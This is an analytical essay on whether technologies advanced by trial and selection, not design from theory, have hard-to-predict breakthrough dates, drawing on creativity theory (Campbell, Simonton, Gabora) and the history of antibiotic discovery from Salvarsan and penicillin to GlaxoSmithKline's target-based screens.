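# Discovery versus design in technology: does progress by trial and selection make breakthroughs hard to time?

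## The argument and its terms

People develop new technology partly by discovery and partly by design. A laboratory looking for a new antibiotic may test thousands of soil samples on bacteria to find the few that kill them, without knowing beforehand which ones will. An engineer who builds a bridge calculates the load it will bear before construction begins. Failed samples are a routine part of the chemists' search, but a bridge collapse is unexpected and leads to an inquiry.

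The difference between discovery and design may affect how well people can predict progress. Builders can estimate when a bridge will open, but there seems to be no similar way to date the next great advance in a field where people try things and see what happens. If that is right, it matters for antibiotics, because bacteria become resistant to the old drugs, and for machine learning, because companies and governments plan around guesses about what comes next. But the argument for it has several steps, and some of its terms have more than one meaning.

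### Search, design and accident

Much of the vocabulary comes from evolutionary biology. *Variation* means producing candidates, which may be molecules, machine parts or ways of training a neural network. Each candidate is a *variant*, and one trial of one variant is an *attempt*. *Selection* means sorting variants by how they do in some test. *Retention* means keeping the winners, so that the next round starts from them. In *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* (2012), the essayist and former options trader Nassim Taleb illustrates retention with a cook who adds a spice to hummus, tastes it, and keeps the new recipe only if it is better, so that a bad spice spoils one bowl but a good one improves every later bowl.

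A technology advances by *selection-like search* when people generate variants, test them and keep those that work. The search is *blind* to the extent that the searchers do not know which variants are likelier to succeed, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell. A blind search need not be random, and it can have a goal. A chemist who tests every bottle on the shelf in alphabetical order follows a strict rule and may know exactly what the right bottle should do, but does not know which bottles are likelier to do it.

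*Analytical design* is the derivation of a solution from a theory good enough to predict that it will work before anyone builds it. The economist Richard Nelson contrasted it with search by trial and error in *The Economics of Invention* (1959), a survey of research on invention. Charles Goodyear, trying to improve rubber, and Thomas Edison, trying to make an incandescent lamp, had little theory to guide them and relied on trial and error. The chemists who developed the contact process for making sulfuric acid could predict closely, with pencil and paper, how the alternatives would perform, so they had far fewer to try. Nelson places fields on a scale between these extremes using the chemist James Conant's "degree of empiricism", the extent to which people in a field cannot predict the results of untried experiments. On this view, a field can move from search toward design as its theory improves,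 because the degree of empiricism falls and with it the expected amount of trial and error.

*Accidental discovery* means finding a useful thing while not looking for it. Wilhelm Röntgen came upon X-rays by accident in 1895, and, as the economist Brian Arthur recounts in *The structure of invention* (2007), the idea of using them to see inside the body followed almost at once. Röntgen had not been looking for a way to photograph bones, whereas Edison knew he wanted a lamp. The two cases pose different problems for a forecaster, although people often attribute both to luck. A forecaster can at least ask how many variants a deliberate search has to cover and how fast the searchers are getting through them, but an accidental discovery involves no such search to measure.

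Most projects mix analytical design with trial, often within a single machine. The laser printer began with the idea that a laser could paint an image onto a copier's drum. Its developer, Gary Starkweather, planned to sweep the beam across the drum with a rotating mirror of many facets, and calculated that neighbouring facets would have to line up to within six arc-seconds. Machining to that tolerance cost too much, so he designed a lens that made small errors harmless. This was fairly pure analytical design. But engineers also suspected that intense laser light would wear out the drum's coating, and no calculation settled the question. Starkweather ran a long series of tests, which showed that the worry was groundless.

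Theory can also make a search less blind without replacing it. The American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology describes a project at MIT in which James Collins and coworkers trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules to predict which ones stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, then applied it to libraries of more than 107 million molecules. This produced a ranked list of candidates. Researchers still have to test such candidates, but they can start with those ranked highest.

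Even a project that starts from good theory usually ends with some testing. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, quote the innovation scholar Keith Pavitt, who says that theory can rarely predict how a device will perform in use with enough certainty for engineers to skip the prototype. Trial and error in a field is therefore only weak evidence that its breakthroughs are hard to time. The argument depends on how much of the field's progress comes from trial and error, and on how little the people doing it could foresee.

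### The three premises

Written out, the argument about timing goes like this:

1. The technology advances mainly because people try variants whose success they cannot foresee.
2. The time until such a search succeeds is widely spread.
3. Design from theory would make the date much easier to predict.

Conclusion: revolutionary advances in that technology are hard to time.

Premises 1 and 2 nearly establish the conclusion on their own. Premise 3 attributes the difficulty to trial and selection. Many people think the timing of any technology is hard to predict. *Timing Technology*, an essay about startups, argues that forecasters are often right about what will eventually come but much worse at predicting when. If that were equally true of designed technologies, trial and selection would not explain the difficulty. Antibiotics would be hard to time because every technology is, and there would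 be no point in asking how much of machine learning is search and how much is design. Premise 3 rules this out by claiming that designed technologies are easier to time.

Premise 3 compares trial and selection only with design from a theory that engineers already have. If somebody must first work out the theory, forecasters have to predict when that will happen, which may be no easier than predicting a breakthrough made by trial and selection.

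The argument concerns only the date of a breakthrough, so its conclusion is also narrower than the complaints that research managers tend to make. Nelson quotes Charles Kettering, a former director of research at General Motors, on the forecasts that people ask of research: "You don't know when you are going to get the thing". Kettering added that you do not know whether it will work, or whether it will have any value if it does. These uncertainties are separate, since a company could be quite sure that a drug would be valuable without knowing what year to expect it. It could also know to the month when an experiment will finish, but not whether anyone will want the result.

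### Three meanings of "hard to time"

Someone who calls an advance hard to time may mean that the wait is long. Or the wait may be variable, so that the same search, begun again from the same starting point, could end much sooner or much later. Or the forecaster may simply not know the rate at which the work is going. Everyday cases show that each can occur without the others:

- A long wait: Halley's comet comes back about once every 76 years, and astronomers can date its next visit.
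- A variable wait: someone rolling a fair die until a six turns up needs six rolls on average, but about as many games end on the first roll as run past the tenth.
- An unknown rate: a tap fills a bath steadily, and a person next door who has seen neither the tap nor the bath cannot say when it will overflow.

A long wait, like the one for the drug, does not make forecasting harder. The other two obstacles do, and more information can remove only one of them. One look at the bath would settle the matter, but the player already knows everything there is to know about the die and still can't tell when the six will come up. If advances in a technology are like the bath, better data should produce better forecasts. If they are like the die, the forecast should be a range of dates, and better data will show how wide the range ought to be without narrowing it.

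Premise 2 is about variability, the case of the die. In practice, variability and ignorance tend to occur together. Chemists who cannot tell which samples will work usually cannot tell what fraction will work either, so they are rolling a die without knowing how many sides it has. This also makes the historical record hard to interpret, because ten years without a success look much the same whether the searchers had decent odds and bad luck or just poor odds.

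"Widely spread" is also a relative term, and the natural comparison is with the typical length of the wait. A forecast accurate to within a year is excellent for something fifty years off but useless for something due in six months. A search can therefore have a wide spread even if every plausible date falls within the same year.

An advance can be hard to time even if it is certain to come. The sociologist S. C. Gilfillan argued in the 1930s that inventions are inevitable once the time is ripe, which would mean that if Goodyear had not found out how to vulcanise rubber in 1839, someone else would have done so soon after. Nelson notes that a critic might ask how soon, and accepting that inventions are inevitable does not answer that question.

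### Breakthroughs, refinements and two ways of counting

The argument's conclusion is about revolutionary advances, but premise 1 is about how a technology advances in general, and most advances are small. A *refinement* improves the best existing solution, while a *breakthrough* opens a new line of improvement. Arthur offers a fairly sharp test for telling them apart. Every technology has what Arthur calls a base principle, the central idea that makes it work, and a radically new technology serves its purpose by a different principle from its predecessors. In the 1930s, for instance, people could detect an approaching aircraft by listening for its engines. Radar detected aircraft by the echoes of radio pulses instead.

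By this test James Watt's steam engine was a refinement, because it added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's engine and kept the same principle. Arthur accepts this result despite the engine's effect on industry, and remarks that improvements sometimes matter more economically than inventions do. So "revolutionary" can refer to a technology's idea or to its consequences, and one can be revolutionary without the other. Nelson, who works with an older division between basic inventions and improvements, warns that the line between them is blurred.

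The argument requires premise 1 to hold for the breakthroughs themselves. A field could satisfy the premise through thousands of small blind refinements and still get its rare breakthroughs by design, and then the conclusion would not follow. Arthur thinks the premise generally does not hold for radical inventions. He accepts that variation and selection describe fairly well how technologies improve, but says that radar did not come from random changes to the radio circuits of the day.

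A breakthrough also has more than one date. The research group AI Impacts, in a post on how major new capabilities come about, suggests that the first version of a technology is almost always of very little practical use and that rapid improvement follows. With penicillin, by Arthur's count, 13 years passed between the first observation and a usable drug. Two forecasters may therefore give dates years apart without disagreeing, because one is predicting the first version and the other the first useful version. A forecast is hard to score unless it specifies which of these events it predicts.

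One can measure a wait in calendar years or in attempts, and the number of attempts that fit in a year changes. Fortune (2026) reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, left an AI agent to work overnight on improving one of the company's AI models. By morning it had run 37 experiments and raised performance by 19%. The gain was a refinement by any definition, but the pace of the experiments affects how many years a given number of attempts takes.

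Suppose that a search will need between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, and nobody can narrow that range. Success would take about three to twenty-seven years at one attempt a day, but only about four weeks to nine months at 37 attempts a night. The range is tenfold in both cases, but at the faster rate it spans less than a year instead of about a generation, so for most purposes the advance is easy to time. The example assumes that faster attempts cost the same and are just as informative, which is often false. Still, it shows that a wide range in the number of attempts needed is not enough to make the date hard to predict. The forecaster also has to know how many attempts people will make per year, and that depends on money, staff and equipment, which have little to do with how blind the search is.

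### Where the idea comes from

The idea that technology evolves is older than Darwin. Dosi and Nelson trace it to Bernard Mandeville, who in 1714 credited the excellence of the warship to many generations of experience, though others credited genius. The modern version in economics owes most to Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), which borrowed natural selection from biology to describe firms that search for better ways to make a profit but are never the perfect maximisers of the textbooks. Winter later conceded, in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, that the programme caught on more in management and technology studies than in economics. Among historians, George Basalla's *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) treated kinds of artefact, such as hammers and steam engines, rather like species, with society selecting among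 the variants. Arthur kept the idea that new technologies combine older ones and put deliberate problem-solving at the centre of invention.

These writers disagree about foresight. In biology, blindness means that variation and selection do not depend on foresight or learning. The philosopher Philip Brey compared three evolutionary theories in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process* (2008) and found that Basalla and the economic historian Joel Mokyr drop this condition, since in their accounts people create and choose variants on purpose. Of the three theorists, only the anthropologist Robert Aunger keeps it, by treating a designer's ideas as the product of blind variation. Nelson sided firmly with purpose in *Human Behavior and Cognition in Evolutionary Economics* (2011), arguing that innovators think, calculate and do research, often from a strong base of knowledge. So one can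 accept that technology evolves and still reject premise 1, which depends on how much the people producing the variants can foresee.

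## How much inventors can foresee

Inventors usually know something about a variant before they try it, but rarely everything. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for more than sixty years about how to describe this partial knowledge, and much of the debate goes back to a 1960 paper by Donald Campbell. The debate bears directly on premise 1, the premise that people advance a technology by trying variants whose success they cannot foresee.

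### Campbell's theory

Campbell's paper, *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*, describes a procedure that requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. Campbell thought this procedure lay behind everything from an animal finding its way round an obstacle to a scientist arriving at a theory. *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of the book *Without Miracles*, quotes the strongest form of his claim, that the procedure is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge".

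In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013), the psychologist Dean Simonton complains that Campbell never defined "blind" exactly and gave only two "connotations". One is that the variations do not depend on the conditions in which they occur. The other is that a correct trial is no more likely to come at one point in the series than at another, and no more likely than an incorrect trial. Trying unfamiliar keys in a lock fits both, since the right key is as likely to come up fifth as first.

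The second connotation, taken literally, requires every variant to be equally likely, which is more than Campbell needed. Someone who always tries the biggest key first isn't giving every key an equal chance, but is still choosing blindly if size has nothing to do with which key fits. Campbell also counted systematic scans, such as the sweep of a radar beam, as blind.

Campbell's most surprising claim was that thinking is itself trial and error, which people carry out on a model of the world instead of on the world. Two people with a sofa and a narrow staircase will imagine tipping it on end, or taking the legs off, before they lift anything. Most of the imagined moves fail, but without any risk of injury. Simonton borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's description of such an inner model, which "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Campbell's own term was "vicarious selection".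 The editors of his last paper explain, in a 1997 memorial issue of the journal Evolution and Cognition, that perception, learning and scientific enquiry all short-cut selection by life and death.

If Campbell is right, design is selection that takes place in the head or on paper. Premise 3, that design makes dates easier to predict, then needs restating, because it compares selection with itself. I don't think this is a serious problem, because design still differs from physical trial in how much effort a failed attempt takes and how far one can trust the result. With the laser printer, arithmetic was enough to reject a mirror, but only tests could settle the worry about the drum. In analytical design, designers can use the model to catch nearly all the failures with little effort.

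*The Principle of Blind Variation*, which follows Campbell's later work, holds that whatever lets people avoid blind trials today is knowledge they kept from earlier trial and error. This may well be true of bridges, whose builders learned a lot from collapses. But the claim is about how the knowledge was first gained, and an engineer who has inherited a reliable formula is not searching blindly, even if earlier engineers had to.

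### A measure of foresight

Simonton tried to turn blindness into a quantity. Suppose an inventor might come up with *k* variants. Each gets three numbers between 0 and 1: *p* is the probability that the inventor thinks of it at the outset, *u* is how useful it will turn out to be, and *v* is how much the inventor already knows about that usefulness. The "sightedness" of the whole set is the average of the three multiplied together:

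S = (1/k) × Σ pᵢuᵢvᵢ

A set with S = 0 is completely blind, and one with S = 1 is completely sighted. Suppose an inventor has four materials to try as a lamp filament, and only one will work. The other three have *u* = 0, so only the numbers for the working material contribute to the sum.

| Search | p of the good material | v of the good material | Materials considered | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
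| No foresight | 0.25 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| A hunch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.06 |
| Full foresight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first search, the inventor has no idea whether any of the materials will work. In the second, the inventor leans towards the right one. The product 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 is 0.25, and dividing it by the number of materials, four, gives about 0.06. In the third, the inventor knows the answer and does not consider the other materials.

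The last row depends on the convention of dropping the three useless materials from the list. If they stayed, the score would be only 0.25, even though the inventor knew exactly which material to use. Simonton avoids this by reasoning that a perfectly sighted person generates only the useful idea, so *k* is in effect 1. Another oddity is that a material the inventor knows to be useless has *u* = 0 and therefore a sightedness of zero, the same as one the inventor knows nothing about.

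A later version, in Simonton's *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022), is better on this point because it defines a variant's blindness by *v* alone. A variant is blind to the extent that its maker does not know its value beforehand, which is also the sense premise 1 requires. This definition also handles lucky guesses sensibly. Someone who always calls heads, and happens to be betting on a coin weighted towards heads, wins often without foreseeing anything.

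The three numbers describe what is in one person's head, so nobody can read them off a laboratory's records. But researchers can ask experts to predict results before the experiments are run, as some have done with ideas in machine learning. They can also look for signs that a search was blind. Simonton expects a blinder search to produce more useless variants before a good one, and the quality of successive attempts to rise and fall unpredictably instead of improving steadily. A searcher may even have to return to something tried and set aside much earlier. Simonton accepts that the theory would fail as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try.

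Knowing that an answer exists is also a kind of foresight, and it matters a great deal for timing. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair up inside the double helix, he knew that one of four possible arrangements had to fit. He could not have said which one, but he would need at most four attempts to find it. Simonton calls this *elimination* and gives each arrangement a *v* of about a quarter. In *exploration*, the searcher does not know whether any variant will work, so there is no such limit on the number of attempts. An example is a fossil hunter digging at a site that may contain no fossils.

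### The objection from expertise

The psychologist Liane Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, thinks that the theory misuses Darwin. Natural selection explains why dark moths become common on dark trees, because mutations for dark wings arise whether or not they would help, and predators then eat the pale moths. If dark trees somehow caused dark mutations, the mutations would explain most of the change and predation would explain little of it. Gabora argues that inventors' expertise similarly biases their ideas towards ones that work, so this bias explains their success rather than selection. In her view, creative people produce a few possibilities intelligently rather than many blindly, because memory links things that share features even when nobody has noticed the connection.

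Gabora also disputes the evidence. Simonton divided Picasso's sketches for the painting *Guernica* into 79 separate figures and asked people to arrange them in order of progress towards the finished work. The results suggested Picasso had not advanced steadily. One sketch shows a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder, an idea that does not appear in the painting. Simonton took this as a sign of blind search, but Gabora replies that drawing the ladder may have changed Picasso's idea of what the painting needed, in which case the apparent detour was progress.

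The reply matters well beyond painting. If searchers learn something from each failure, later attempts have better odds than earlier ones, and the search is less like rolling the same die repeatedly. How much they learn varies between fields. An engineer may learn from a broken filament that the material melts too easily, while a researcher who finds that a soil sample kills no bacteria learns very little about the next sample.

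The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, traces much of the quarrel to the word "blind", which people have used in several senses:

- *Random*: every variant is equally likely.
- *Undirected*: whatever makes a variant useful has no influence on whether it occurs. This is the biologists' sense.
- *Unjustified*: the person producing the variant does not know in advance that it is worthwhile. Campbell moved to this sense in the 1970s.

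A chemist with a good hunch produces variants that are directed but unjustified, so Gabora and Simonton can both describe the chemist correctly while disagreeing about the word "blind". Kronfeldner prefers the biologists' sense because anyone who claims a likeness to biology should not redefine the term to make the likeness hold. But she grants that, even in biology, selection would still matter if variation were partly directed towards what is useful, and would be superfluous only if variation were completely directed.

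Simonton's answer to Kronfeldner is that blindness comes in degrees, just as some legally blind people see better than others. He also denies that the theory depends on Darwin, since the philosopher Alexander Bain published a version of it in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*. In the 2022 article, Simonton admits that his own earlier writings misrepresented Campbell by calling the theory "Darwinian" and by treating blind variations as random. He says the theory never denied the importance of expertise, and that it concerns what happens when people have to go beyond what they know.

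This is a considerable retreat. Gabora had already argued that without the Darwinian part, little of the theory remains except the familiar observation that people generate ideas and then sort through them. *Universal Selection Theory* raises the related worry that the claim may be true by definition. The theory has probably lost most of its interest as an account of creativity. But Premise 1 needs only the familiar observation and some idea of how many candidates people have to sort through.

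Suppose, for illustration, that one compound in 10,000 would work as a drug, but that one in 100 of those an expert picks would work. Expertise has cut the average number of attempts from 10,000 to 100, so Gabora is right that knowledge explains most of the success. The search will be much shorter, but the expert still has to test the compounds and cannot predict which attempt will succeed, so the date of the discovery remains hard to predict.

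### Propellers and proteins

Some work is hard to place on the scale. The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti describes an example in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). From 1916, William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University tested model aircraft propellers in a wind tunnel. Theory could not yet predict a propeller's performance well enough for designers to rely on it, so Durand and Lesley chose five features to vary, such as the pitch and width of the blades. They made 48 models, covering every combination of three values for one feature and two for each of the other four. Vincenti calls the method *parameter variation* and argues that it let engineers get the data they needed without waiting for an adequate theory.

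Durand and Lesley did not know in advance how each model would perform, which makes the tests fairly blind in Simonton's sense. But they knew which features were worth varying, and they knew how to use the results because the laws of similarity relate a small model's behaviour to that of a full-sized propeller. Unlike Edison, who needed one filament that worked, they wanted a table of propeller data, which is useful even if most of the propellers in it are mediocre.

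Nobody could foresee the results of these trials, but anyone who knew how long one test took could have estimated when all 48 would be finished. Not knowing which variant is best makes the end date uncertain only if the work stops at the first success, or if nobody knows how many variants will be needed.

Directed evolution, a way of improving proteins, is closer to biology. Researchers take the gene for an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction), introduce random mutations, test the resulting enzymes for the property they want, and start the next round with the best. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In an early experiment, published in 1993, Keqin Chen and Arnold wanted the enzyme subtilisin E to work in a strong organic solvent, where it normally does badly. After several rounds, they had a version 256 times as efficient as the original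 in a mixture containing 60% of the solvent.

Researchers plan every detail of the procedure, but they don't design the enzyme it produces. They work in small steps because the number of possible variants rises steeply with the number of changes. An enzyme might be a chain of 300 amino acids, each of which could be replaced by any of 19 others. That gives 5,700 ways to change one amino acid and more than 16 million ways to change two. A laboratory can test several thousand variants, keep an improved one and repeat the process, but it would struggle to test every pair of changes.

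Experienced researchers therefore have limited foresight. They can't say which mutation will help, but they may have a fair idea of how many variants they need to screen to find one. This works best when the starting enzyme already does a little of the job, so that the test can detect slight improvements. If the enzyme has no trace of the desired activity, researchers have nothing to improve on. Directed evolution is thus better suited to refinements than to breakthroughs, and predicting when refinements will arrive would not show that anyone could do the same for a breakthrough.

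### Accidents that may not be so accidental

Simonton's measure does not separate accident from deliberate search, because *v* can be 0 in both. Artificial sweeteners seem to be a clear case of accident. *There is way too much serendipity*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, collects the stories. One chemist discovered aspartame after licking a finger to pick up a piece of paper. Another discovered cyclamate after putting a cigarette down on the bench and smoking it again. A researcher who had not washed his hands tasted saccharin on his bread. Sucralose was supposedly discovered when a researcher told to "test" a compound mistook the word for "taste".

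The essay uses drug trials to estimate how many compounds chemists must have tasted to find sweeteners so often. The United States has about 19,000 approved prescription drugs, and people take about 40% of them by mouth. About half of late-stage trials fail, 60% of them because the drug does not work. The essay estimates from these figures that trial participants have swallowed at least 4,000 harmless but ineffective drugs. None became a commercial sweetener. The essay concludes that if fewer than one compound in 4,000 is a good sweetener, chemists must have tasted at least 20,000 to find the five that people use.

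The essay makes a similar argument about LSD, which Albert Hofmann also ingested by accident. Many drugs act on the same brain receptors, but drug trials do not seem to produce anything like an LSD trip, so compounds that do must be very rare. Yet Hofmann found one of the most potent in its family. The essay suggests that other chemists had been ingesting weaker relatives for years without noticing much.

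I would not put much weight on the figure of 20,000. Even if the 4,000 were right, finding no sweeteners among them would not rule out a rate as high as about one in 1,300, which would still leave about a 5% chance of finding none. At that rate, five sweeteners would take about 6,700 compounds. The 4,000 is itself probably too high, because the official count is of drug products, many of which contain the same molecule. Drug trials were also a poor way to find sweeteners, because a pill is mostly filler, often with a coating, and a company that noticed a sweet taste in a failed drug might have had no interest in the food business. Some of the stories may also have been embellished.

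The basic idea holds up fairly well despite these problems, partly because the compounds are so strong. The most potent sweeteners are thousands of times sweeter than sugar, and people can feel the effects of about 25 millionths of a gram of LSD. A trace on the fingers or in the air is enough. Chemists could therefore test huge numbers of compounds unintentionally and would notice only the extraordinary ones. Hofmann's accident also happened during a deliberate search for medicines, in which he was working systematically through a series of related compounds.

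If so, the discoveries looked like isolated strokes of luck because nobody was counting the failures. A forecaster in 1900 could not have known that a sweetener was coming. But someone with a rough idea of how many new compounds chemists handled each year, and how often they ate without washing their hands, might have guessed that discoveries of this kind would continue. Predicting which discovery would come next, or when, would have been much harder.

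### Unexpected subjects in medical research

The sweeteners are a handful of cases that people remember because they make good stories. Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, studied a broader sample of more than 90,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) first funded between 2008 and 2016. The NIH assigns disease and research-area categories to its grants but not to the resulting papers, so the researchers trained a program on the grants and used it to categorize about 1.2 million papers, counting a paper once for each grant that supported it. They called a paper's category "unexpected" if the grant did not have it.

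By this measure, 70% of the papers had at least one unexpected category. Some categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", and the figure fell to 58% when the researchers merged similar ones. Adjusting for the program's mistakes lowered the two figures to 66% and 55%. Supporters of unplanned research could cite these figures as evidence for their long-standing claim that discoveries come from unexpected directions. Their opponents could point out that only 13% of the papers had no category in common with their grant, so most of the research was at least partly on topics the NIH had intended to fund.

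A paper can fall into an unexpected category without being a lucky breakthrough. Diabetes often damages the kidneys, so a grant labelled only for diabetes might lead to a paper on kidney disease without surprising anyone. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call unexpected may not have been unexpected to the investigators. The label also doesn't measure importance. When the researchers looked only at the most cited papers, down to the top 1%, their main figures changed by at most 1.4%. If unexpected subjects were a good sign of a breakthrough, they would probably be noticeably more common among these papers.

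## How antibiotics were found

Antibiotics are a good test of premise 1. A useful antibiotic has to kill bacteria, or stop them growing, at a dose the patient can tolerate. For most of the twentieth century, nobody could tell from a compound's structure whether it would do this, so chemists had to test compounds to find out. They usually had some idea of where to look, and some of these ideas were much better than others.

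### Dyes and arsenic

The German physician Paul Ehrlich knew that some dyes stain microbes without staining the tissue around them. He reasoned that a chemical that attached selectively to microbes might also poison them selectively. His laboratory first tried dyes on the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, then tested hundreds of arsenic compounds. In 1909 his colleague Sahachiro Hata found that compound 606 cured syphilis in rabbits, and the company Hoechst began selling it as Salvarsan the next year. An earlier assistant had dismissed 606, and having to return to a discarded option is one of Simonton's signs of a blind search.

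Gerhard Domagk, at the German company Bayer, took up dyes again and tested them on mice infected with streptococci. He probably tried no more than several hundred. In 1932 a red dye saved the mice, and it was later sold as Prontosil, the first sulfa drug. Its colour had nothing to do with its effect, because the body splits the dye and releases a colourless substance, sulphanilamide, which stops the bacteria from growing. Prontosil does nothing to bacteria in a dish, so Domagk would have missed it if he had not used live animals. Chemists had known how to make sulphanilamide since 1908, but nobody had thought to try it on an infection.

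Ehrlich's idea about dyes was therefore a good guide to what to test, even though it was wrong about why Prontosil worked. Both men had a theory, but neither could have used it to predict which compound would work.

### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident. In September 1928 he came back from holiday to his laboratory at St Mary's Hospital in London and noticed that a mould had contaminated a dish of staphylococci and that the bacteria near it had died. He published the observation in 1929 but could not purify the active substance, and he used the crude liquid mainly to keep unwanted bacteria out of his cultures. For most of the next decade hardly anyone worked on penicillin as a medicine.

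The work that made penicillin a drug was deliberate. Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, came across Fleming's paper while surveying research on natural substances that kill bacteria, and he and Howard Florey chose penicillin as one to study. Their colleague Norman Heatley worked out how to extract it. In May 1940 the group gave eight mice a lethal dose of streptococci and treated four of them. By the next morning, only the four treated mice were alive. The first patient, a policeman with a severe infection, improved for several days in early 1941 but then died because the supply ran out.

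After that the main problem was making enough penicillin. At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, researchers found that the mould yielded far more in corn-steep liquor, a by-product of making starch. They also tested moulds from many places and got one of the best from a rotting melon. Other researchers exposed its descendants to X-rays and ultraviolet light and kept the mutants that made the most penicillin. By the summer of 1944 the Allies had enough to treat the wounded in Normandy.

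Nobody could have predicted when Fleming's accident would happen. But Arthur counts 13 years between the observation and a usable drug, and much of that delay came from a lack of effort, since the Oxford group needed only about a year of serious work to reach the tests on mice. The later search for better yields also involved a fair amount of trial and error, because nobody knew which mould or mutant would do best. But the workers were looking for refinements, already knew that the drug worked and could measure every gain, so a planner in 1942 had much more information than anyone had in 1927.

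### Waksman's soil bacteria

Selman Waksman, a soil microbiologist at Rutgers University in New Jersey, turned this kind of luck into a routine. Microbes in soil compete with one another, so some of them might make substances that kill their rivals. Waksman concentrated on streptomycetes, a group of soil bacteria that grow in threads. The method had five steps:

1. Spread diluted soil on a plate of nutrient jelly, so that single microbes grow into separate colonies, and pick out the streptomycetes.
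2. Let them grow, then cover them with a layer of the bacterium to be killed.
3. Look for a clear ring, where the test bacterium has failed to grow.
4. Grow the microbe at the centre of the ring in bulk, extract the active substance and find out whether it is already known.
5. Try new substances on animals, to see whether they cure infections and whether they are poisonous.

Waksman's group searched thousands of cultures for the clear ring that Fleming had seen by chance. Their first finds, actinomycin in 1940 and streptothricin in 1942, were too toxic to use. In 1943 Waksman's student Albert Schatz found streptomycin, the first drug that worked well against tuberculosis.

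Drug companies copied the method. Between 1943 and 1957, researchers screening soil microbes found six major classes of antibiotic: the aminoglycosides (which include streptomycin), chloramphenicol, the tetracyclines, the macrolides, the glycopeptides and the rifamycins. A class is a family of drugs with a common chemical core, so each one opened a new line of improvement and counts as a breakthrough. The searchers needed little theory. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* (Boyd, Teng and Frei, 2021) notes that they recorded only "growth" or "no growth", and usually worked out how a drug acted later, often many years after its approval. Testing compounds on living bacteria in this way, without first choosing a molecule inside them to attack, is called *whole-cell screening*.

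After about twenty years the method stopped yielding new antibiotics, because companies kept finding the same compounds. Suppose one streptomycete in 100 makes a certain antibiotic and one in a million makes another. After testing 10,000 streptomycetes, a company will have found the first antibiotic about 100 times and will have only about a 1% chance of having found the second. To get an even chance of finding the second, it must test about 700,000, and by then it will have found the first about 7,000 times. Companies find the common antibiotics first, and each repeat takes some work at step 4 before anyone recognises it, so the search for new ones slows even if the number of plates stays the same.

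This record strongly supports premise 1 for the first generation of antibiotics. The searchers had a good idea of which microbes to test but could not tell in advance which would yield a drug.

### Seventy screens at GlaxoSmithKline

In 1995 researchers published the first complete genome of a bacterium. Drug companies could now read a bacterium's genes, pick a protein it cannot live without, and look for a compound to block that protein. This method, called *target-based screening*, seemed more analytical than searching soil samples for antibiotics. In *Drugs for bad bugs* (2007), David Payne and colleagues describe the largest well-documented attempt, at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). Over seven years the company evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 high-throughput screens, in which robots test huge collections of compounds.

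The company looked for genes that many bacteria share, that humans lack, and that bacteria need to survive. The numbers shrank quickly at each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Genes evaluated | more than 300 |
| Genes shown to be essential | 160 |
| Screens | 70 |
| Screens that gave any hits | 16 |
| Leads | 5 |
| Leads that chemists optimised | 2 |
| Compounds in human trials | 0 |

A *hit* is a compound that has an effect in the test, and a *lead* is one good enough for chemists to start improving. The count of essential genes comes from *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases* (Hopkins, Bickerton and colleagues, 2011). The last two rows come from a talk by Karen Shaw of Cubist Pharmaceuticals, included in the National Research Council's *Challenges in Screening* (2014).

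Five leads from 70 screens is a success rate of 7%. Gupta and colleagues report a similarly low rate of 6.5% at Pfizer in *Towards new business models for R&D for novel antibiotics* (2011). They combined the success rate with the odds at later stages of development and estimated that a company would need 2,066 screens to get one antibiotic that works in a new way, compared with 24 screens per new drug in other fields. At GSK's pace of ten screens a year, 2,066 would take about two centuries. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few leads, but the strategy would be hopeless even if the estimate were far off. People in the industry often put the cost of one screen at around $1 million, which would mean about $14 million per lead, before the expensive work of turning it into a drug.

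The screens failed partly because compounds could not get into the bacteria. A target-based screen usually tests compounds on a purified protein in a well, but in a living bacterium the protein sits behind one or two membranes. Gram-negative bacteria, such as *E. coli*, have two, as well as pumps that remove much of what gets through. Many hits blocked their protein in the well but had no effect on the cell. Shaw added that when a compound did kill bacteria, it often did so through general toxicity rather than by acting on the chosen protein.

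Resistance was a second problem. A single mutation can change a protein enough to stop a drug from binding to it, so a drug with only one target may soon stop working. In the National Research Council's *Technological Challenges in Antibiotic Discovery and Development* (2014), Lynn Silver, a consultant who spoke at the same workshop, described a promising drug that blocked leucyl-tRNA synthetase, an enzyme that bacteria use to make proteins. In a clinical trial, resistance appeared in four of 34 patients after one day of treatment. Two of GSK's five leads targeted enzymes of the same family, so they might well have met resistance too if they had reached clinical trials.

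Silver found that most antibiotics that work well on their own hit several targets at once, or a target that several genes encode. Hopkins and colleagues point out that penicillin and its relatives have to block at least two of a group of similar proteins, and that a bacterium can lose any one of several of these proteins without harm. GSK's theory that a good target is a single essential gene was sensible, but a search based on it would pass over the targets of the most successful antibiotics ever found.

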